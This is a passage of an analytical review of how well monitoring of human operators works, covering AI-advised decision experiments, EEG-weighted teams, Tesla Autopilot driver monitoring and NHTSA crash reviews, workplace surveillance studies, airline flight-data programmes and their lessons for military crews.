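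Henrique and Santos replayed records from three earlier experiments, so no operator ever saw these marks. The experiments covered speed dating, the risk of releasing defendants, and the diagnosis of bowel growths. The last is the most interesting here because it involved 21 endoscopists, doctors who do such examinations for a living. Their accuracy, converted from the points in the paper, was 80 per cent alone and 85 per cent with the AI's advice. The AI was right 87 per cent of the time, and the best of three bandit algorithms was right 96 per cent of the time.

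That last figure probably overstates what the method could do in practice. The worst of the three algorithms scored 75 per cent, below the doctors working alone, and a different algorithm came first on each set of records, so a user would have to know in advance which to choose. The algorithm also received the right answer after every diagnosis. The records contain 8,619 diagnoses of 504 growths, about 17 for each, so part of its score may come from recognising growths it had already seen. Henrique and Santos acknowledge that feedback in real work can be late, noisy or missing. An intelligence unit that quickly received the right answer for every target would have much less need of the algorithm.

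Brain signals offer another way to weight judgements. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG from 17 people who looked for targets from a simulated drone in virtual reality. A coloured marker showed whether the AI judged each object to be a target. Participants had two and a half seconds to answer, then rated their confidence. The idea was that the brain may register what a person sees before the AI's opinion changes their answer.

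The participants worked alone. Baker and colleagues later combined the participants' records into every possible team of up to eight and compared ways of reaching a team decision. The table gives the accuracy of eight-person teams in poor light.

| How the team decides | All trials | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 89.4% | 99.0% | 42.7% |
| Answers weighted by stated confidence | 91.1% | about 99% | 54.4% |
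| Brain signals only | 91.4% | about 96% | 68.3% |
| Stated confidence and brain signals | 93.3% | 99.6% | 63.2% |

The approximate figures follow from the others, which imply that the AI was wrong in about 17 per cent of trials. Baker and colleagues emphasise the last column, for trials when the AI was wrong, where brain signals beat a majority vote by almost 26 points. But a team does not know when the AI is wrong, so the column for all trials better shows what it would gain. Across all trials, brain signals alone were only 0.3 points better than asking people how confident they were, which needs no sensors. Using both added another two points. When the AI was wrong, the best member of each team was right 82.6 per cent of the time, more often than any of these methods, but a commander would have to identify that person in advance.

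Baker and colleagues point to more than 11.7 million simulated decisions. That number makes the averages precise for this group, but the 24,310 possible teams of eight all draw on the same 17 people, so the simulations are little evidence of how anyone else would perform.

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) compared an instant but less accurate AI with a slower, more accurate one. The participants match those in the earlier paper in number and average age, so they may be the same people. The teams were again simulated. When the instant AI was wrong, individuals were right 50.2 per cent of the time, and teams of eight that gave more weight to certain response times were right 74.2 per cent of the time. Adding brain signals raised this to 81.8 per cent. When the slower AI was wrong, individuals were right 61.1 per cent of the time. Brain signals raised the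 accuracy of teams of four from 85.9 to 92.8 per cent, but teams of eight scored 100 per cent without them.

A perfect score is reason for some caution, because a majority vote among eight people who are each right 61 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would be right only about 73 per cent of the time. Either the weighting was extremely informative or there were few trials with wrong advice. Speed and accuracy also changed together, so delay alone may not explain the difference. Still, the result suggests that giving people time to look before the AI gives its advice could protect a team as well as an EEG cap does, with much less trouble.

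### Remedies that need no monitoring

The simplest such remedy is to make people answer before they see the machine's advice. The software treats everyone alike and keeps no record of how well each person performs. This is a "cognitive forcing function", a step that makes people stop and think. A 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited by Ma and colleagues, found that such steps can reduce over-reliance on AI. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, about half of the people using adaptive workflow said that answering first made them put more effort into the task.

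*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the limits of having people answer before they see advice. The researchers gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, then saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right half the time, about twice as often as people in a pilot study were. When correct advice was labelled high confidence or wrong advice was labelled low confidence, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after participants saw the advice, compared with two points when the labels were reversed.

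People who had found the right answer sometimes abandoned it for wrong advice labelled as high confidence. Fregosi and colleagues measured the ratio of right answers abandoned to right answers kept, which was 0.46 when the wrong advice had a high confidence label and 0.14 when it had a low one. Low confidence labels on correct advice did even more harm, because people then kept their own wrong answers about six times as often as they accepted the right one, by a similar ratio.

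People who answer first can therefore still be misled by a machine that is confidently wrong. Better confidence labels help, and they too require no information about the operator. But a real system would probably produce less than the 20-point gain, because high-confidence advice in the well-labelled puzzles was always right, whereas even a well-calibrated system is sometimes confident and wrong.

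Feedback, combined with payment for correct answers, also made Shaw and Nave's participants better at rejecting a chatbot's errors. The performance of the drone operators who coped with their second storm unaided suggests that experiencing the machine when it performs worst can help even without feedback. An armed force could provide both feedback and this kind of experience in training.

None of the experiments compared joint monitoring with these remedies directly, so its additional benefit is uncertain. It seems to have two main advantages. It can avoid interrupting when the operator is already doing the right thing, as the storm warnings and Pred-RC did, and this should become more valuable over a long watch. It can also identify when the operator is more likely to be right than the machine. In the income task this added perhaps four or five points, though part of that gain may be due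 to people answering first.

Even with the written message, people gave the drone 37 per cent of the storm inspections. An instructor could use a record of their choices to see which operators had ignored the warnings and ask them why. Neither a reliability display nor a rule about answering first provides that information, but this use of the record remains untested.

### From crowdworkers to crews

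These experiments lasted minutes or hours, and most participants had no training in the task. The storm results in the first drone experiment cover about two minutes of work per person. People may heed a new message for two minutes but come to ignore it over a six-month deployment, particularly if many of the warnings are false.

The machines also failed far more often than a fielded system should. The drone in the first experiment was wrong in one inspection in ten even in good weather, and in half of them in the storm. If a machine is wrong once in a hundred cases, an operator who sees 20 cases a day meets an error about once a week. Monitoring then has fewer errors to prevent, and it is harder to learn whether monitoring works. But each error may be more dangerous because the operator has stopped expecting it.

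Training could change the results in either direction. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public did, so a cue would have fewer errors to correct. They also responded more strongly to an official assurance about the adviser, so they might obey a wrong cue more readily than a crowdworker would. The best evidence that professional skill does not solve the problem by itself comes from the endoscopists, who did better with the AI's help than alone, but not quite as well as if they had followed it every time.

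Participants in these experiments could also do the task without the machine, usually by looking at the same picture. A trust cue that warns against relying on the system is much less useful to an air defence operator whose only view of the target comes from that system. That operator needs a second source of information or permission to wait, which the cue does not provide.

A trial in a military simulator could answer much of this. One group of trained operators would receive warnings based only on the machine's condition, another would always answer first, and a third would receive warnings that also took account of their performance. If their scores varied about as much as those of Ma and colleagues' participants, about 50 operators in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Detecting half that difference would take about 200 in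 each group, more than ten times as many as took part in the HRL experiment.

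## Driver monitoring in partly automated cars

Christianson and colleagues base most of their case for monitoring operators on partly automated cars, where carmakers already monitor drivers in everyday traffic. These cars control their own speed and steering, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Volvo's Pilot Assist are examples of this kind of automation, which engineers call Level 2. Monitoring can keep drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, at least for half an hour on a test track. Nobody has yet shown that it makes drivers rely on the automation only in situations it can handle, or that it prevents crashes.

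### How a car monitors its driver

The simplest monitor is a torque sensor in the steering wheel, which detects the driver's hands only if they turn the wheel slightly. Some cars instead use touch sensors or a camera that tracks the driver's eyes or head. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, point out that no car on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, so the software has to infer attention from hands and gaze.

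If the software detects no sign that the driver is paying attention, it starts a series of warnings. In the 2020 Tesla Model 3 that Mueller and colleagues studied, the first warning was a small grey icon of hands on a wheel, with a flashing blue light and a written instruction to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did nothing, the icon turned red and the car sounded one tone, then two. Finally, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The car could skip some of these stages, depending on the driver's behaviour and the traffic.

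Cars are much worse at detecting their own limits. Software can sometimes recognise that glare or dust has blinded a camera, but it cannot warn the driver about a stationary lorry it has failed to detect. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is concerned that Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, may also fail to notice poor visibility or to warn drivers about it. NHTSA stepped up its investigation of the system in March 2026. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and followed nine crashes, one of them fatal.

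This is a limited form of joint monitoring. The car can prompt the driver for more attention where its designers expect trouble, such as at junctions, but it cannot compare how much the driver is relying on it with how likely it is to be right at that moment.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, tests how well these monitors work. Its engineers cover the camera, hide the driver's face, look down, and take their hands off the wheel or hold a phone-sized foam block. IIHS expects a visual and audible warning or its equivalent within 10 seconds, a third kind of warning or an emergency slowdown within 20, and a slowdown within 35 at the latest. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. None met all the requirements for monitoring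 the driver. Only Super Cruise met all those for emergencies, but it scored "poor" on monitoring in the detailed table in IIHS's *partial automation safeguards*. That table covers no model newer than 2024, and the two Tesla systems in it ran software from before Tesla's December 2023 recall.

### Drivers who looked and still crashed

A driver can trust a car too much even if the car passes all these tests. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments at Volvo Cars with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes before the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it.

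With so few drivers, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 39 per cent. The figure also combines results for the car and the bag, and some drivers may have thought the bag was safe to drive over. Still, a driver camera would have recorded these drivers as attentive. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers did not understand that they needed to act. Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the drivers could see the object for themselves.

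Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility did not prevent the crashes either. Christianson and colleagues recommend this kind of education for military operators, but here the half hour of faultless driving that followed may have outweighed it.

Drivers who do respond to a hazard also seem to respond later when they are supervising automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, compared drivers' responses to three hazards. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with automation than when driving manually, and came closer to a collision.

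Drivers can expect too much of a partly automated car even when it monitors them. In an IIHS survey of 600 regular users, reported by CBT News, 53 per cent of Super Cruise users and 42 per cent of Autopilot users were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, compared with 12 per cent of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. Of the three systems, only Super Cruise and Autopilot locked out inattentive drivers, according to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*. The survey does not show that lockouts raise trust, because users of those two systems may have expected more simply because the cars could do more. But lockouts had clearly not reduced trust to a sensible level.

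### Behavioural adaptation

Christianson and colleagues cite University of Chicago economist Sam Peltzman on behavioural adaptation. Peltzman found that the rate of road deaths did not fall after safety measures were introduced, which he attributed to drivers taking more risks because they felt safer.

Suppose a device halves the chance that a crash will kill someone. If drivers respond by crashing twice as often, the number of deaths stays the same, as Peltzman claimed. If they crash only 20 per cent more often, deaths still fall by 40 per cent. Christianson and colleagues acknowledge that later work found the relationship less clear-cut than Peltzman thought. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, also cite a series of studies in which cars with crash-avoidance features had significantly better crash records than cars without them, so riskier driving cannot have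 cancelled the whole benefit of those features.

Partial automation is different because it is meant for convenience, and drivers may use the attention it frees for something else. Reagan and colleagues lent 29 people in the Boston area a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist for four weeks each and filmed them. Groups A and B had ten people each and group C had nine. Between groups, Volvo updated the software, first to keep the automatic steering on more continuously and then to make the hands-on-wheel warnings more urgent. The table shows the share of motorway driving time drivers spent on distractions such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

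| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) oversimplifies the study by summarising it as showing more distraction with Pilot Assist in all three groups, because groups A and B were less distracted with it at first. Their later increase in distraction looks like growing complacency, but the evidence comes from very little driving. Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in total in the second fortnight, so their distraction rate of 24.7 per cent amounts to about nine minutes.

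Group C provides firmer evidence, with 26 hours of Pilot Assist use. Its members were distracted about a third of the time from the beginning, even though they had the new, more urgent warnings. They also did more motorway driving than the other groups, and their training had emphasised the system's benefits, so the comparison cannot show what effect the new warnings had. Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on, and some may have done so because they wanted to do something else, such as eat.

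Christianson and colleagues also say that adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front but does not steer, leads people to take risks such as looking at a phone. The Volvo study gives mixed evidence for this. Group A was significantly less distracted with cruise control than without it in both fortnights, but group C was more distracted with it in the first fortnight.

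### Learning to satisfy the monitor

Drivers can also adapt to the monitor itself. Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people with no experience of partial automation as they used a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Each began with half an hour of instruction and an hour of practice on the road. At the time, Autopilot monitored them only through the torque sensor, while the researchers' cameras recorded what they did.

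In just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half of these cases, they had at least one hand on the wheel but were not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. On average, they responded within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings went past the first stage, and 16 ended in a lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts, so losing Autopilot for the rest of a trip did little to change that person's habits.

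Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage warnings per 1,000 miles rose by 26 per cent, while escalated warnings fell by 64 per cent. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car escalated its warnings. Video showed them looking away from the road, taking both hands off the wheel and doing other things more often around the time of the warnings. They also took their hands off again sooner after a warning stopped. The car's record of escalations alone would have wrongly suggested that the drivers were becoming more attentive.

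This is good evidence that people can satisfy a monitor without paying attention, but it does not show that the reminders made drivers less attentive overall. The study had no comparison group without reminders, and drivers in such a group might have looked away for longer. The researchers coded behaviour only around the warnings, not over whole trips, and Tesla changed the software repeatedly during the study. The effect on safety is also unclear, since the drivers' lapses may have become shorter as well as more frequent.

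Mueller and colleagues see some hope in the result, because drivers who learn a monitor's rules so quickly might also learn better rules. A camera-based monitor could require drivers to look at the road, which is at least closer to paying attention than nudging the wheel is. But the Volvo test-track study showed that even drivers who are watching the road may not act.

### What the crash reports show

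Christianson and colleagues base their final call for monitoring on the claim that operators failed to watch the system effectively in all automated vehicle accidents. A year after their essay, the US regulator published a large review of Tesla crashes that does not support the claim that this happened in all accidents.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes between 2018 and August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly on. Investigators examined 446 in detail, using video and vehicle data, and relied mainly on Tesla's accounts for the other 510.

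| NHTSA's classification | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of grip, such as on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver unintentionally cancelled the steering | 111 | 0 |
| Test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Could not be determined | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |

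Excluding the last two rows leaves 744 crashes. NHTSA blamed another vehicle for 165 of these, or 22 per cent. In a further 145, the car lost its grip and generally left its lane almost immediately, so even an attentive driver would have had little time to regain control. Some of the drivers in both groups may have been looking away, but the review does not show that they were.

The frontal crashes fit the essay's argument much better. Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them, and in 59 of those it was visible for at least five seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 156 metres in that time. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, can stop in about 117 metres. Yet in 82 per cent of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

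NHTSA concluded that these drivers were not sufficiently engaged in driving. Many were probably looking elsewhere, but the Volvo experiment suggests that others may have been watching the obstacle and expecting the car to brake. These drivers would also respond late or not at all, so the brake record would look the same in both cases, but a stricter camera would help only the drivers who were looking away.

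The review also undermines the inference that operators need to be monitored because they did not monitor the machine. Tesla was already monitoring these drivers, and NHTSA found that they had crashed despite meeting Tesla's criteria. If anything, the crashes are evidence against weak monitoring. They cannot show how much better monitoring would help, because they exclude the journeys on which inattentive drivers were lucky or attentive drivers prevented a crash.

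Monitoring drivers through the steering wheel may also have created a hazard. A Tesla user quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it hard to show the car that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off. In the 111 crashes where drivers unintentionally cancelled the automatic steering, the car often kept controlling its speed, so the drivers may not have realised that they had to steer. NHTSA does not say how many of them were responding to a reminder to hold the wheel.

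NHTSA's investigators put much of the blame on weak driver monitoring combined with a design that encouraged drivers to trust the car. Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched its own steering off when the driver persisted, while competing systems let drivers steer and then resumed. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, drivers of cars with shared steering are more inclined to take an active part in driving. NHTSA also thought that the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to trust the system too much. Changing the steering or the name would require no new information about the driver.

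### Whether Tesla's recall worked

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, to change Autopilot by a software update. The company did not accept NHTSA's analysis but made the changes voluntarily. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five:

- an optional way of switching Autopilot on that makes an accidental steering override cancel the speed control too
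- stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and signs off the motorway
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in some models

According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 98.8 per cent of the cars had the update by January 2026, but this figure does not show whether the update worked. NHTSA had opened an inquiry into the remedy in April 2024, after learning of 20 crashes involving updated cars, nine of them frontal. When the cabin camera was covered, its test centre could not find any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Recalled cars did not use the new method of switching Autopilot on by default, and drivers who chose that method could turn the setting off again, even while driving.

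Twenty crashes in about four and a half months is between four and five a month, compared with an average of about 17 a month for the same three types of crash in the last year that NHTSA had analysed. The difference may overstate the improvement, because the count of 20 was preliminary and included only cars that already had the update. To compare crash rates, NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage of cars with and without the update. It also asked how many strikes and suspensions each car had received, which could help show whether drivers who often fail the monitor crash more. Digital Trends' timeline, which runs to October 2026, lists the opening of the inquiry but no outcome.

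Tesla could have measured the effect directly by sending the update to a randomly chosen half of the cars first. The fleet had 68 known frontal crashes in the last year analysed. If the update halved the risk, a year-long trial would see about 17 crashes among the updated cars and 34 among the others. It would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting that difference. But a regulator might reasonably refuse to leave a million cars with a known defect for that long.

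IIHS sees no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, although a 2018 issue of its magazine reported that adding Autopilot lowered collision claims. Neither statement separates the effect of driver monitoring from that of the automation.

### Newer cameras and newer rules

Since 2024 Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. According to its owner's manual, this monitoring does not work if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* describes a congressman's September 2026 letter that cited 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. The videos show that the monitor can fail, but nobody knows how many sleeping drivers it woke.

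On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. When Digital Trends reported the crash, investigators had not confirmed that the system had been on.

US regulators mostly respond to problems after a car is on sale, through investigations and recalls, while European regulators must approve a system first. The Dutch vehicle authority gave Tesla's Full Self-Driving provisional approval in April 2026, and a vote on EU-wide approval is due in December at the earliest. After Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading, Tesla offered to sell the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving".

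China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars in July 2026, to take effect a year later. It covers how the car interacts with the driver and requires tests by outside organisations. Cars at those levels do not need constant supervision in some conditions, so the standard does not address how to monitor a driver who is supposed to supervise the car constantly.

### From drivers to military crews

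Military crews are in some ways better suited to monitoring than drivers are. Armed forces select their operators and can retrain or reassign one who keeps ignoring warnings. A squadron could easily find someone like the Tesla driver with 12 lockouts in its records. Crews also train for much longer than the 90 minutes that Mueller and colleagues gave their participants, which leaves time to practise with unannounced faults.

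Military discipline could help or harm operator monitoring. A commander can order operators to check the machine and enforce the order. But operators have more reason than drivers to learn how to look attentive, because failing the monitor could end an operator's career, while a driver loses only a convenience.

Driver cameras are useful because the designer knows the driver should watch the road, and what the driver sees there does not depend on the car's software. An analyst who reviews drone footage can similarly open the frames and judge them for herself. For a Patriot crew with only its display to go by, a record of where people looked would be much less useful.

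Cars can also respond fairly safely to a driver who ignores every warning by slowing down and stopping. An air defence battery under missile attack has no such safe response, and software that locked an inattentive crew out of the automation would take it away when they most needed it. De Winter and others tested the opposite arrangement in a simulator experiment with 91 people, some of whom drove themselves with automation as a backup if an eye tracker detected distraction. Such a backup makes sense for steering, but a weapon that fired on its own whenever its crew looked away would be far more dangerous.

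Unlike drivers, military crews face an enemy who can choose when to attack. An attacker who learns how a monitor works could send decoys to set off warnings until the crew stopped heeding them, or strike while the crew was responding to one.

Armed forces would also find it harder to learn whether monitoring works. A fleet of two million cars produced only 68 known frontal crashes in a year, so a force with a few hundred operators might wait decades for enough accidents to compare. It would instead have to plant faults in exercises and compare how many its crews caught with and without the monitor.

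## How people behave when they are monitored

Monitoring changes how people work, and those changes have to be counted among the drawbacks of premise 4. Operators may feel more stress, lose trust in the people who read the record, or start working to look good in it. Most of the evidence comes from civilian workplaces, where electronic monitoring has slightly raised stress on average without clearly improving performance. The best example in favour of monitoring comes from aviation, where airline pilots have accepted routine analysis of their flights under strict limits on who may see the data and how they may use it.

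### Offices and call centres

*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022), the largest review, combined 94 samples with 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but it did find that monitored workers were more stressed, whatever form the monitoring took. The same team's preprint, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), covers 73 samples and gives detailed figures. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, Saarland University, 2022) combined 70 samples, some of which probably appear in both reviews.

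The table gives the correlation between monitoring and each outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Preprint, 73 samples | Saarland review, 70 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |

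These effects are small. Suppose an employer monitors half its staff and stress follows a bell curve. If the correlation between monitoring and stress is 0.11, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than an unmonitored one about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no correlation. Siegel and colleagues say that even a small effect may matter to people who are monitored at work for years.

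Laboratory studies may also understate how stressful monitoring is. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between monitoring and stress in real workplaces and none in laboratories, where participants had no job to lose. But most of the workplace studies compared existing jobs or relied on surveys, so part of the difference may arise because employers monitor stressful jobs more closely. Monitored workers also misbehaved slightly more, for example by idling online (a correlation of 0.09 in 11 samples). Siegel and colleagues suspect that workers retaliate against a sign of distrust, and union representatives quoted in *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, also thought that surveillance made workers feel distrusted. But this correlation, too, may arise partly because employers monitor more where staff already misbehave.

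The evidence that monitoring destroys trust in the employer is weaker than these complaints suggest. In the preprint, monitored workers felt their privacy had suffered (0.34, from four samples), but on average they rated their treatment about as fair as other workers did (−0.04, from ten samples). Results varied widely between samples, with monitoring doing considerable harm in some workplaces and apparently helping in others.

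None of these studies measures the intended benefit of joint monitoring. Many counted output, such as calls handled or entries typed, but a military operator should often slow down and check the machine. Monitoring could lead people to catch more errors without changing their output. The extra stress is more directly relevant, because software that treats stress as a sign of distrust could classify an operator's unease about being watched as doubt about the machine.

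### How airlines analyse their flights

Many airlines routinely examine data from ordinary flights, not just from accidents. The US version is called Flight Operational Quality Assurance, and airlines join it voluntarily. FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, describes how it works:

1. Recorders on the aircraft store measurements from its sensors, usually once a second. Some can store more than 2,000 kinds of measurement.
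2. Maintenance staff remove the data, or the aircraft sends it by wireless link, and it goes to an office that usually belongs to the airline's flight safety department.
3. Software hides anything that could identify the crew.
4. The software flags "events", such as a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute on the approach to landing. It also takes standard measurements from every flight to establish what is normal.
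5. A team from the airline and the pilots' association checks whether each event is real. An aircraft that seems to have strayed from its approach path may simply have been switching to a parallel runway.
6. If the team needs to know what happened, a "gatekeeper" can look up the crew for a limited time and talk to them. The gatekeeper is normally a captain chosen by the pilots' association, and nobody may approach an individual pilot without the gatekeeper's agreement.
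7. The team looks for patterns across flights, recommends changes and checks whether they worked.

The FAA says pooled data has been more useful than detailed data from single flights for finding the causes of systemic problems. If aircraft of every type descend too fast at one airport, the cause is probably something about that airport, but if only one type does, the airline should look at how it flies that type. The same reasoning would apply to joint monitoring. If every analyst accepts false marks in haze, the unit should examine its software, training and workload before it blames any of them.

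Several rules limit the use of this data for discipline. Under a US Department of Transportation rule, the FAA will not use data from an approved programme to take enforcement action against an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The airline gives the FAA only pooled data without names. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) protects this data from public release.

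The enforcement rule restricts the regulator, so pilots depend mainly on the gatekeeper for protection from their own managers. According to AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, only the gatekeeper can see details such as the date and flight number.

### Why pilots accepted it, and whether it works

Acceptance took a long time. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that promotes air safety, reports that the FAA issued its 2004 guidance after about ten years of discussion and rule-making with airlines and pilots' unions over legal protections. By 2026 the US had 57 programmes, with four more awaiting approval, according to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*, a statement the agency wrote to renew its permission to collect the data. The only public comment on the renewal came from the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest US pilots'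 union, which supported the programme.

This shows that skilled professionals can accept close monitoring. The programmes offered a gatekeeper, a limit on punishment and the prospect of safer flying together, so it is unclear which of these mattered most to them.

There is surprisingly little evidence that these programmes improve safety. In 2004 the FAA thought that their wide use "could have significant potential" to reduce accident rates. Its 2026 statement repeats the phrase and gives no measured reduction. A clean comparison would be difficult because airline accidents are rare, airlines chose whether to join, and they introduced other safety measures over the same years. An airline can still count steep approaches before and after it changes a procedure. A fall would be useful evidence, though it would not show how many accidents the change had prevented.

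The US armed forces also analyse flight data, under the name Military Flight Operations Quality Assurance. But a squadron has no union to choose a gatekeeper, and a commander responsible for safety also influences promotions. Military crews therefore have more reason to doubt that data collected for safety will be used only for safety.

### Cameras in the cockpit

Pilots have been much less willing to accept cameras. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, has called for image recorders in airliner cockpits since 2000, because other recorders may not show what the crew saw or which pilot moved a control. The Air Line Pilots Association opposes the cameras, though it supports analyzing flight data. It argues that video would invade pilots' privacy, could leak to the public and would be easy to misinterpret.

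The two positions are consistent. Software can remove the flight number from a table of descent rates without making the table less useful, but a video of a pilot's face identifies the pilot. A camera also records the person, whereas flight data mainly describes what the aircraft did.

Joint monitoring would often resemble camera surveillance, because gaze, heart rate and checking times all describe the operator, and a unit has to identify operators to retrain them. A log of which answers the operator opened, accepted or overrode is less intrusive and would probably meet less resistance. It also contains some of the most useful evidence for an alert.

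### Working for the record

The first danger is that operators will do what is measured and neglect the rest of the task. In a 2002 study by Stanton and Julian, cited by Siegel and colleagues, employees concentrated on the parts of their work that their employer monitored and disregarded the others. The GAO reports that some workers jiggle a computer mouse to meet activity targets, much as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

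An analyst could do the same if her supervisor counts the frames she opens. She could open 60 frames for five seconds each and have a perfect log in five minutes, although checking them properly would take an hour. That log would be worse than no log, because the supervisor would think that someone had checked the marks.

Monitoring works best when it measures something that people can achieve only by doing the work. Siegel and colleagues describe a 2020 field experiment by Gosnell and others in which airline captains cut their fuel consumption, especially when they had a limit to meet. The measure worked because saving fuel was the actual aim. Similarly, an instructor can plant known errors in the software's output and count how many the analyst catches, since the analyst cannot improve that score just by opening and closing frames.

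The instructor would also have to count the correct marks the operator rejects, or the operator could score well by rejecting everything. If she learns to recognise the planted errors, she may still miss real ones.

### Who gets the blame

A detailed record of the operator can make the operator look responsible for faults elsewhere in the system. Researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". In her 2019 paper, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, she writes that the operator takes the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

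The Tornado shootdown shows how this could happen. A monitor might have recorded how long the Patriot crew looked at the missile symbol, their heart rates and how soon they fired, but not the broad classification criteria, the missing codes or the years of training to engage early. An investigator who started with the crew's data could easily have concluded that they should have waited.

But records can also clear operators. Data showed that Tesla drivers had met the company's own criteria for attention, which helped investigators trace crashes to the system's design. Without such records, an organisation can claim that its operator was careless. The objection therefore applies most strongly to a record that covers only the operator.

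A joint record should be fairer, provided it includes what the machine displayed, what its designers already knew about its faults and what orders the crew had. Whoever controls the record still has an advantage. For example, the US regulator relied mainly on Tesla's own account of many crashes. Operators and independent investigators would need access to the machine's half of the record, which a contractor may resist on the grounds that its software is secret.

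### Careers and privacy

Data on an operator's fatigue and hesitation can give useful warning, but it could also be used to end the operator's career. GAO's *Digital Surveillance* (2025) draws on 122 studies and interviews with 11 organisations. All 11 said that employers could misinterpret productivity data, and seven said that employers could use monitoring tools for purposes other than the intended one. These warnings come from interested groups and researchers, and do not show how often either problem occurs.

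Armed forces have similar temptations. A promotion board choosing between two officers might want to see which one reacts faster or sleeps better, even if the unit collected the data only to plan its watches. Current sensors are too unreliable for a fair comparison.

Punishing hesitation could also make over-trust worse. An analyst who spends a minute on a doubtful mark may be doing what the unit wants. But if her record shows only that she is slower than her colleagues, she can improve it by accepting the software's answer sooner.

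Despite the privacy concerns, there is still a strong case for collecting some of this data, because a tired operator can kill people who never agreed to take the risk. But a commander deciding whether someone is fit for duty tonight does not need a year of heart data. The unit could report only whether the operator is fit, then delete the underlying readings. It could also start with hours on duty, which it already knows.

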